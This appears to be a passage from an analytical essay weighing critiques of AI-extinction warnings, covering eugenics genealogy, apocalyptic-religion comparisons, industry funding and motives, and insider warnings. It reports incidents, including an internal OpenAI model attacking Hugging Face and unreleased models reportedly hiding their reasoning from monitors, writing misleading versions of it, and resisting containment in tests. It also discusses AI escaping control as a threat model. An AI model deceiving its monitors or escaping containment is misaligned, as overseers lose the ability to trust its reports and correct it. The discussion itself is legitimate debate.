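Transhumanism may even make some of the warnings more believable. Torres quotes a 2024 MIRI report saying that failing ever to build smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic", and accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding this view from their readers. Perhaps they should have been more open. But people who long for superintelligence and still want everyone to stop building it are arguing against their own hopes, as Wilma would be if she admitted that acid rain is serious. This adds only limited credibility, because someone who overestimates what AI can do will tend to exaggerate both the promise and the danger.

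Whether a particular person's belief is justified therefore depends on what it is based on. Someone who worries about AI only because all their friends do should worry less after learning that the friends got the idea from the same few writers, but a person who has studied the premises and found good support for them has no such reason to change their mind. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the only question that matters about Yudkowsky and Soares's book is whether it is correct. That is the right question, but most readers can't answer it without relying on someone else's word for part of the answer.

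### Does it show that the movement has distorted priorities?

Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument here because they criticize the movement's present members as well as its ancestors. They say that racism, classism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". If this is true, it matters regardless of what Huxley believed, and *Against TESCREALISM* does little to answer it by pointing out that descent from prejudiced people doesn't make a movement guilty.

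The evidence for it is uneven. A scoring system that gives people points for a high IQ is evidence about the organization that tested it, and old mailing-list messages are evidence about the people who wrote them. Neither shows how common such attitudes are today, or whether they are more common than among, say, lawyers or other engineers. Movements can also drop their founders' views. *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* grants many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that newer versions of longtermism, such as Toby Ord's, avoid them.

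Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argue that AI safety research ignores anti-Blackness because of the field's intellectual roots. They tried to measure what the field neglects, and they said in advance which results would count against their expectations. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only 8 mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Only 11% mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

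These figures show a real division between the two fields, but part of it comes from the definitions. Each paper went into exactly one category, and research on discrimination counted as ethics, so a paper by safety researchers mainly about racial discrimination would probably have been counted as ethics. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers that focus on race, 55% of them at the three ethics conferences. At the other seven conferences, only about one paper in 600 focused on race. Neglect of race is therefore common across technical AI research, most of which has nothing to do with extinction, so the safety movement's particular origins may not be needed to explain it. But if the neglect is harmful, researchers should correct it whatever its cause.

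Values also affect how much attention the extinction claim should get. Torres explains in the 2023 Truthdig article that Bostrom's canonical definition of existential risk includes anything that ruins humanity's long-term potential, which Bostrom puts at up to 10^58 digital people. Someone who doesn't care whether those people ever exist can still object to the deaths of everyone alive now.

Brennan says the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts, and that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". Whether this is right depends on how likely extinction is. With 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which would be a priority on almost any moral view. A one-in-a-billion chance amounts to 8 expected deaths, and only someone who counts enormous numbers of future people would reorganize their life around that. Brennan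 says that people who worry about AI generally think the danger is neither remote nor tiny, and that philosophers in these movements treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve. If so, most of them could leave the 10^58 future people out of their reasoning and still be worried.

Yudkowsky and Soares's values matter more when they say what should happen after the danger has passed. Torres distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it dies out without leaving successors, and argues that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about the second. Yudkowsky has said he isn't concerned about "being replaced by a better organism", only that the organism won't be better. His view is a good reason to ask what he means by a safe future before helping him build one, but it has no bearing on whether an uncontrolled AI would kill us.

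### Does it show that nobody should build AGI?

Gebru and Torres also have an argument against AGI that doesn't depend on the history of the movements behind it. They argue that engineers can test a system for reading X-rays because they know what it is for, but nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, which makes it inherently unsafe. They also object to the environmental harm from large models and the treatment of workers. Torres cites a company OpenAI hired, which paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to sort through descriptions of violence and abuse.

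The link to Galton and eugenics doesn't affect whether these objections are sound. The pay was low whether the people in charge were transhumanists or just wanted to make money, and people with ugly motives could still build a useful and safe machine. The history might help predict what developers will do with AGI, but that depends on the attitudes of the people now running the companies. The philosopher Seth Lazar has criticized the TESCREAL account as highly polemical and said it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which leaves open how much of the race these ideologies explain.

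The case against AGI also doesn't depend on the extinction argument being wrong. Torres wants a permanent ban on building superintelligence, partly because they think nobody could ever control it. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop until somebody learns how to control it, so the two sides want almost the same thing now, even though they disagree sharply about the distant future.

### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

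Torres also calls these ideologies a secular religion. RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that Torres thinks the people who fear AI and those who want to speed it up share the same futuristic faith, even if they have a "clash of eschatologies", or doctrines about how the world ends. Epstein finds digital deities, moral codes and threats of damnation in the tech world in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*.

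Torres also offers a psychological explanation, which The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) quotes. Torres says the believers were a "bunch of 20th-century atheists" whose lives lacked the meaning that religion used to provide. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. A need for meaning might make people expect something enormous to happen, but if it leads Andreessen to expect paradise and Yudkowsky to expect extinction, it doesn't explain why either of them expects one rather than the other.

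The comparison is more useful as a claim about track records. People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it has not happened. According to Torres, Yudkowsky himself predicted in 1996 that computers would overtake humanity in 2021, and soon changed this to 2025. He also predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010, and said that his own team would probably build a superintelligence around 2008 or 2010.

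How much this counts against extinction arguments depends on which other predictions you group them with. This is the generality problem again. If you group them with every prophecy of doom, the success rate is zero, but nobody would be left to record a correct prophecy that everyone will die. If you group them instead with scientists' warnings about technology, the record is mixed. For example, chemists who warned in the 1970s that certain gases would damage the ozone layer were right.

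Predictions of doom are best divided by how people arrived at them. A preacher who calculates the date of the apocalypse from scripture would announce the same date whatever was happening in the world, so we can't learn anything from his failures about people who use evidence. Someone forecasting the effects of AI can observe what AI systems do and revise the forecast. It is fair to compare forecasters to the preacher if they only move the date each time it passes and never reconsider their reasons for it.

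Yudkowsky's early dates are good evidence that his predictions about timing were unreliable, but weaker evidence about whether what he predicted will ever happen. People who expected flying machines were wrong for centuries before they were right, while those who expected perpetual-motion machines are still wrong. The only way to tell which case applies is to examine the technology itself. The premises about goals and control don't include a date, so failed dates don't refute them.

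### Support from outside the movement

Some people who worry about extinction didn't come to that worry through any of the seven ideologies. Two examples are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists best known for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Torres wrote in 2023 that it was unfortunate they had joined the "doomers". Silva and Oduro quote Hinton as saying that digital intelligence could replace us as the "apex intelligence", and that he considers this a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

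Their opinions are most valuable on the premise about capability, since they understand how these systems learn and how quickly they have improved. They know less about whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity, since nobody has seen one try. They also aren't completely independent of the movement, because they could have read its arguments before making up their minds, but they were in a good position to notice technical mistakes in those arguments. Anyone who cites them should also mention the experts who disagree, for the same reason that a campaigner shouldn't quote only the coal directors who admit that acid rain is serious.

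Tests of AI systems depend even less on anyone's outlook. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests what advanced models can do, including whether they can carry out cyberattacks. Whether a model can break into a well-protected network without help does not depend on what the testers think about the far future.

A success like that would support part of the premise about capability, because breaking into networks is one of the abilities an AI might need to escape control and acquire resources. It would be weaker evidence if the test was easy, for example because nobody defended the network during the attack.

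A critic could reply that the movement influenced which tests the institute runs. Silva and Oduro say that AI developers, government safety institutes and nonprofits now decide which risks get measured, and they think racial harm gets less attention as a result. That is a fair complaint about priorities, and published tests may give a lopsided picture of what AI does to people, but the choice of tests doesn't determine whether a model passes them.

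Tests of this kind barely change the case for the other premises. Breaking into a network is far easier than defeating humanity, so Torres's question about how an AI would kill everyone still needs an answer. And attacking a network because testers said to doesn't show that a model has goals of its own. Someone could accept that AI systems are excellent hackers and still expect them to break into networks only when people ask them to.

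## Dismissing AI extinction arguments because of funding and motives

Other critics care more about who profits from the fear of AI extinction now than about where that fear began. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

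Critics explain warnings like these in three ways. AI companies may use them to advertise how powerful their products are, or to win rules that keep competitors out. Or the warnings may be common because a few rich donors paid to create a field that produces them. Each explanation depends on different facts. The first works only if danger attracts customers or investors. The second requires a particular rule that would hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself. The third could be true even if no company gained anything from the debate.

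### Warnings as advertising

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Serazio argues that companies seeking enormous investments need their technology to seem enormously powerful, and few things sound more powerful than a machine that could end civilization. Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He uses the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds the hype it is supposed to attack. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, adds that stories about rogue AI get companies into the news.

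Serazio and Seymour criticize the warnings for what they do for business, and neither accuses anyone of lying. Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anybody intends them to, and Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. The warnings' effect on business is no reason to think the danger is small, and Serazio allows that the danger may be real.

Seymour has a separate argument that the danger is a fantasy. He says that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. When researchers say that a model has a goal, they are describing a regularity in what it does, and he thinks people who warn of extinction mistake that regularity for something that causes the model's behavior. This objection addresses the extinction argument itself, though it may prove less than he wants. A chess program can take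 your queen without having an inner life, and an AI that regularly resisted shutdown would be hard to turn off whatever we called its goals. Whether or not the objection succeeds, its strength doesn't depend on whether anyone makes money from fear of AI.

The evidence that fear sells AI is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had become a favourite with business customers partly because of its focus on safety. But customers who value safety aren't looking for a product that might kill everybody. Talk of extinction is more likely to appeal to investors. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. The sale shows that talk of extinction hadn't scared investors off, but not that it had attracted them, since the company's customer base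 had also grown very quickly.

Journalists at TechCrunch disagreed about this before the sale. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report of their discussion, says that Kirsten Korosec thought investors might value a company more highly because its models seemed dangerous. Sean O'Kane pointed out that some recent incidents didn't look like carefully packaged publicity. In one, an internal OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It seemed to O'Kane that the companies might not fully understand what their models were doing.

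Even if the motive is real, it counts against the warning only if it leads people to exaggerate this danger. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) argues that it does, based on the industry's record. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, Elon Musk promised a man on Mars, and Mark Zuckerberg promised that we would work and shop in the metaverse. These failures suggest that technology executives overestimate what their technology will do, which is a reason to be careful about their forecasts of AI's capabilities. But all three were promises that something would go well. They tell us little about how often executives are wrong when they warn that their own product could be a disaster, because executives in most industries rarely give such warnings. Jones also says that none of the industry's alarms about AI, including loss of control, has come true, but that claim is hard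 to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face.

The wish to sell chatbots can't explain how the extinction argument arose, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the danger before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. It could still explain why companies repeat the argument. If a profit motive is a reason to distrust companies' warnings, it is also a reason to distrust their advertisements, which seem meant to reassure. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment.

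Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that the danger from AI is serious. An AI company would warn about it 60% of the time if it were serious, and 40% of the time if it weren't, because warnings are good for business. Its warning should then raise your estimate to 27%. If the company would warn equally often in both cases, you should stay at 20%. A critic who proves that the warnings are pure advertising therefore gives you a reason to return to 20%, but not to go lower.

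### Warnings as a way to win favourable rules

During Prohibition, many American Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited by selling alcohol illegally. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen (2023) compared the debate over AI to Prohibition. As SiliconANGLE (2023) summarizes it, his "Baptists" spread a moral panic about AI, and his "bootleggers" take advantage of it. On this view, a leading AI company might welcome strict rules because smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow them.

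Andreessen also questioned the Baptists' motives, which he said he wouldn't normally do. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another investment firm, accuses him of psychoanalysing his opponents instead of addressing the issue. It says his only remark on the issue itself is that AI doesn't want anything because it isn't alive. That isn't quite fair, because he also asks what testable hypothesis the worriers have and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. Those are good questions, and people who worry about AI should answer them whatever either side thinks of the other's motives.

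His comparison is also awkward to use against the extinction argument, because alcohol damages the liver no matter who profits from banning it.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made the more specific charge that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks was answering an essay, quoted by 404 Media, in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had written that AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming startups.

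Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a longer published reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but had supported California's SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly. That law requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He also said that tens of thousands of startups are Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense.

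The exemption is the best part of this reply, because anyone can check it in the law without trusting Amodei, and a rule that doesn't apply to startups is a poor way to shut them out. His point about customers is weaker, because a company could be happy to sell its models to thousands of startups and still prefer that none of them build a competing model.

Sacks's charge may fit other proposals better. In July 2026 Amodei denied that he wanted to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He did want "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" to undergo mandatory safety testing, as Capital Brief reports. A developer that gives its models away might find it harder to pay for the tests than one that sells them, so the rule could help Anthropic. But someone who sincerely feared these models would also ask for mandatory testing, so we can't tell from the proposal which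 motive is at work.

Cases are more informative when fear and profit favour different positions, or when companies with similar interests disagree. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to require licences for developing advanced AI, and critics said this would protect OpenAI from competitors. Clark, of Anthropic, opposed licensing the same year because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic was also an established developer that might have gained from licences, so its commercial interest doesn't explain his position very well.

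It is also unclear whether wanting regulation makes people exaggerate. A company could ask for a self-serving rule and still describe the danger accurately, especially if the danger is the best argument for the rule. Many people who make the extinction argument would also gain nothing from a licensing scheme. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, don't sell AI and want everyone to stop building it.

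### A field that a few donors started

Open Philanthropy was a grant-making organization funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that the organization was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Bordelon that this would push Congress towards distant dangers and away from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes.

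| Recipient | Grant |
|---|---|
| Horizon's first group of fellows | Nearly $3 million (2022) |
| RAND, a think tank | $5.5 million for AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity (2023) |
| Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021 |
| Center for AI Safety, which organized a 2023 statement about extinction | $5.2 million (2022) |
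| OpenAI | $30 million (2017) |

The funders also had personal and financial ties to AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said that fellows shouldn't write laws on subjects where their backers might gain.

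In response to the accusations, Horizon said that it didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks or tell fellows which offices to join. RAND said that its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied that money motivated the group or its grantees, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's answer needs some qualification, because Bordelon found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though the document also said that candidates needn't share any particular worldview.

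This charge is easy to establish, unlike the other two. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it said that it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 onwards (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Lazzaro (2023) described the influence in Washington as covert, though some details in Bordelon's report, such as which think tanks had Horizon fellows, came from Horizon's own website.

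Proving that advisers were funded doesn't prove that the money changed their minds, but funding can make an opinion look more common than it is even if it didn't. Suppose that 1,000 people study AI and 100 of them think extinction is a serious danger. A donor who cares about that danger hires 80 of the worried people and 20 of the others to advise politicians. Now 80% of the advisers are worried, compared with 10% of the field. The advisers may all be honest and hold the same opinions they would have held without the money, but a senator who counts their opinions will greatly overestimate how many researchers are worried.

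The donor charge is a good reason not to treat the number of worried experts in Washington as a measure of opinion in the field, but it is a much weaker reason to reject any particular claim they make. If a RAND researcher argues that AI could help terrorists make a virus, people can check the biology, and they should also ask whether RAND has published the evidence against its view.

The amount spent on AI is easy to overstate. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a 2026 report by an advocacy group, says that Coefficient Giving has distributed $3.9 billion and that Moskovitz has made $135 million in political donations, all to Democrats. The donations might explain some politicians' interest in his causes. But the $3.9 billion also covers work such as malaria vaccines, housing and farm animals, so it isn't a measure of spending on AI.

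The donors' financial interests don't all favour alarm. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was worth billions when the company went public, yet he has said on social media that AI is advancing too fast for society to control, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety funding depends on the companies' share offerings. An existing $36 million grant supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Researchers who hope for grants from Anthropic's founders have an interest in the company's success, which might lead them to criticise it too gently. Someone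 who distrusts safety researchers because of their donors should therefore also worry that the researchers understate the danger.

### The Distraction Argument

The charges about hype and influence often appear together in an argument that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects versions of this argument from a *Nature* editorial, remarks by Timnit Gebru and other sources, and reconstructs it as follows.

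1. Talk of AI extinction has these effects:
   - (a) It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - (b) Technology executives dominate the public discussion of AI policy and argue for regulating themselves.
   - (c) AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - (d) Politicians focus their legislation on AI that may exist in the future.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
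3. So it distracts from those harms.

The argument is valid, so whether it is sound depends on its premises. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

They accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But they think ChatGPT explains the rise better, and also explains why more people began to worry. They accept that executives are prominent in the debate too, but executives were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. The executives' existing money and power seem enough to explain their prominence.

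Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards future risks. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images in 2024, Google's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. That year, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that saw such warnings as free advertising would have had less reason to stop them.

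Swoboda and colleagues' clearest evidence is about politicians. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. On the second premise, attention to one danger doesn't have to come at the expense of another, though they grant there may be some trade-offs. They conclude that the claims about distraction are "largely unsupported".

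That verdict seems right about legislation, at least up to 2024, but too hasty about investment. They say there is no evidence that talk of extinction increased investment. Yet Seymour points out that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried about how people were developing AI. Fear of AI therefore helped start two of the companies that now attract the most money. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, goes further and says that investors put in billions more every time someone warns that AI will kill us all. He may be right, but rising investment and rising alarm could both result from better models.

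Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The institute would prefer the Distraction Argument to fail. That is a reason to stop treating the paper as neutral and to look harder for what it might have left out. For example, the claim that interest in present harms has grown or held steady rests largely on one blog post by Erich Grunewald, so it makes sense to look for contrary studies. It also makes sense to ask whether the paper reconstructs the argument in its strongest form, because the paper says it isn't trying to capture each critic's exact position.

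But Uuk's employer has no effect on which bills Newsom signed, and it doesn't make ChatGPT any less likely to have caused the investment boom. Six of the seven authors list only academic affiliations, but this doesn't settle much either, because the paper gives its evidence and readers can judge that instead of anyone's job.

Even a successful Distraction Argument would not be evidence about the size of the danger, because a true warning can also distract people from another problem. For example, a fire alarm can distract students from an exam when there is a real fire.

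### Sceptics with something to gain

People who worry about AI can dismiss their opponents in the same way. Andreessen, who advised people to stop "freaking out" about AI, is a venture capitalist (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*). Sacks is also a venture capitalist. Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he said that current problems with AI deserved our full attention and dismissed much of the rest as speculation.

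Clegg and Andreessen do have interests at stake, and companies have more often hidden dangers than invented them, which gives some reason for suspicion. Clegg's reassurance can reasonably be given less weight than a similar statement from someone outside the industry, but concluding from his job that AI is dangerous would be a genetic fallacy. Pointing to either man's job also doesn't answer Andreessen's question about a testable hypothesis.

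Other sceptics have no such interest. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity very unlikely and speculative. Gebru is one of the AI companies' harshest critics. Anyone who dismisses scepticism as industry propaganda has to explain why people like Mitchell and Gebru share it.

AI companies themselves can gain from either message, depending on who is listening.

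| Audience | What a company might gain from warning | What it might gain from reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Its technology seems powerful | Strict laws and lawsuits seem less likely |
| Customers | It seems careful and honest | Its products seem safe to use |
| Lawmakers | Rules that burden its rivals | Fewer rules for itself |
| Possible recruits | Its work seems important | The work seems harmless |

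Krabbe and Walton raised this problem about a coal company director, whom critics can attack whichever side she takes. If a critic can explain anything a company might say by its self-interest, self-interest doesn't help predict what the company will say. It helps more when we know which audience matters most to the company at the time. For example, a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to impress investors, but also a reason not to tell them that it has no plan for controlling its product.

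Marcus, who thinks fears of extinction are absurd, shows how a sceptic can use facts about a speaker fairly. He rejects attempts to discredit Coxon with false claims about how long he worked at Anthropic and unsupported claims that he was a Democratic operative. He says Coxon's experience at OpenAI and Anthropic qualifies him to testify about what people there believe, but not about how the wider world works. Marcus also argues that nobody has convincingly explained how a superintelligence would get from wanting to take over to killing every human. That argument, like Torres's similar objection, needs an answer on its merits.

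### Hinton's departure and the warnings from staff

A warning deserves extra trust if the speaker would have preferred not to give it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he said he left mainly so that he could criticize the company freely, and that he was worried about the effects of its AI. Leaving a prominent job to say something unwelcome is a sign of sincerity. But he was 75 and already famous, so he had less to lose than most people who resign in protest.

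His departure may matter more because it meant he no longer had to consider what his warnings would do to his employer. That makes it harder to explain them as advertising for Google, though being sincere doesn't make him right. If even he felt he couldn't speak freely while working there, the public statements of people who still work at AI companies may also be a poor guide to what they think.

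Coxon was 27 and said he was leaving the industry, so he probably had more of a career to give up. Anthony Ha, another TechCrunch journalist, thought this set Coxon apart from executives who talk about the risks but stay.

Some parts of Hubinger's statement deserve more trust than others, as with Merck's report on Vioxx. His claim that AI could kill everyone might make Anthropic look powerful, and it makes his own job look important. But he also said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one. A company has little reason to advertise that, particularly two months before selling shares. Nobody is well placed to know the chance of extinction, but he should know whether such a plan exists.

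The November 2026 Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported warnings from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or wrote a misleading version of it. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

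These warnings look like statements against interest, because many Anthropic employees own shares that they can't sell until spring, according to Pollard. The shares might lose much of their value if the warnings led to a long pause. But if Korosec is right about investors, a frightening story could push the price up. The sources were also anonymous, which protected them from losing their jobs but means readers can't tell what any of them stood to gain or lose. Some may have worked elsewhere, since Mills also spoke to people outside the companies.

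Two dozen sources can't show how common these views are among thousands of employees. A reporter who looks for worried people at a large company will usually find some. It would help to know how many employees Mills asked and how many said they weren't worried.

The companies' replies give some support. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said "the hardest safety work is still ahead". Neither reply is a denial, but both make the company sound responsible.

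The report's most useful claims are about what happened in tests. Employees can observe these results directly, and outside investigators could confirm them by examining the models and records. If the claims are true, they support the premise that developers don't know how to give AI the goals they want. But people can agree that a model is unsafe to release without thinking that it could exterminate humanity, and these sources are no better able than Hinton to judge how likely that is.

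### Where incentives matter directly

In estimating the risk of extinction, we can use a speaker's incentives at most to judge how far to trust the speaker. Incentives matter more in policy, where we often have to decide who should write the rules and who will obey them.

Congressional fellows are one example. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the congressional ethics office, told Bordelon that there should be full disclosure of where the fellows come from. Disclosure is a good rule even if everything the fellows believe about AI is true, because a senator who knows that a draft law came from someone with ties to Anthropic can check whether any of its clauses would favour Anthropic.

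The licensing dispute shows why checking is still necessary. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would strengthen existing monopolies. Levine said the opposite, that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and give an advantage to smaller ones that build less dangerous systems. Levine's employer had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which is a reason to examine his claim closely. But whether licensing would favour large companies depends on what a licence would cost and who would need one, and the proposal contains those details.

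Incentives matter most when a company asks people to trust it. Anthropic told Mills that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". This is a prediction about the company's own behaviour, so the pressures on the company are direct evidence about whether it will come true. Anthropic has just taken more than $80 billion from investors, who will expect a return. Employees' fears about Anthropic's executives are also relevant, because the employees know them. A lawmaker could reasonably require outside inspections instead of relying on the promise, without judging whether Anthropic's leaders are sincere.

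None of this helps us decide whether Hubinger's 10% is too high or too low. Ha pointed out that the figure is a personal judgment, with no calculation that anyone can check. To assess it, we would need Hubinger's reasons for thinking that an AI could have the wrong goals, escape control and defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Someone could agree with Hubinger about the danger and with Sacks about Anthropic's strategy, and would then want strict rules that Anthropic had no part in writing.
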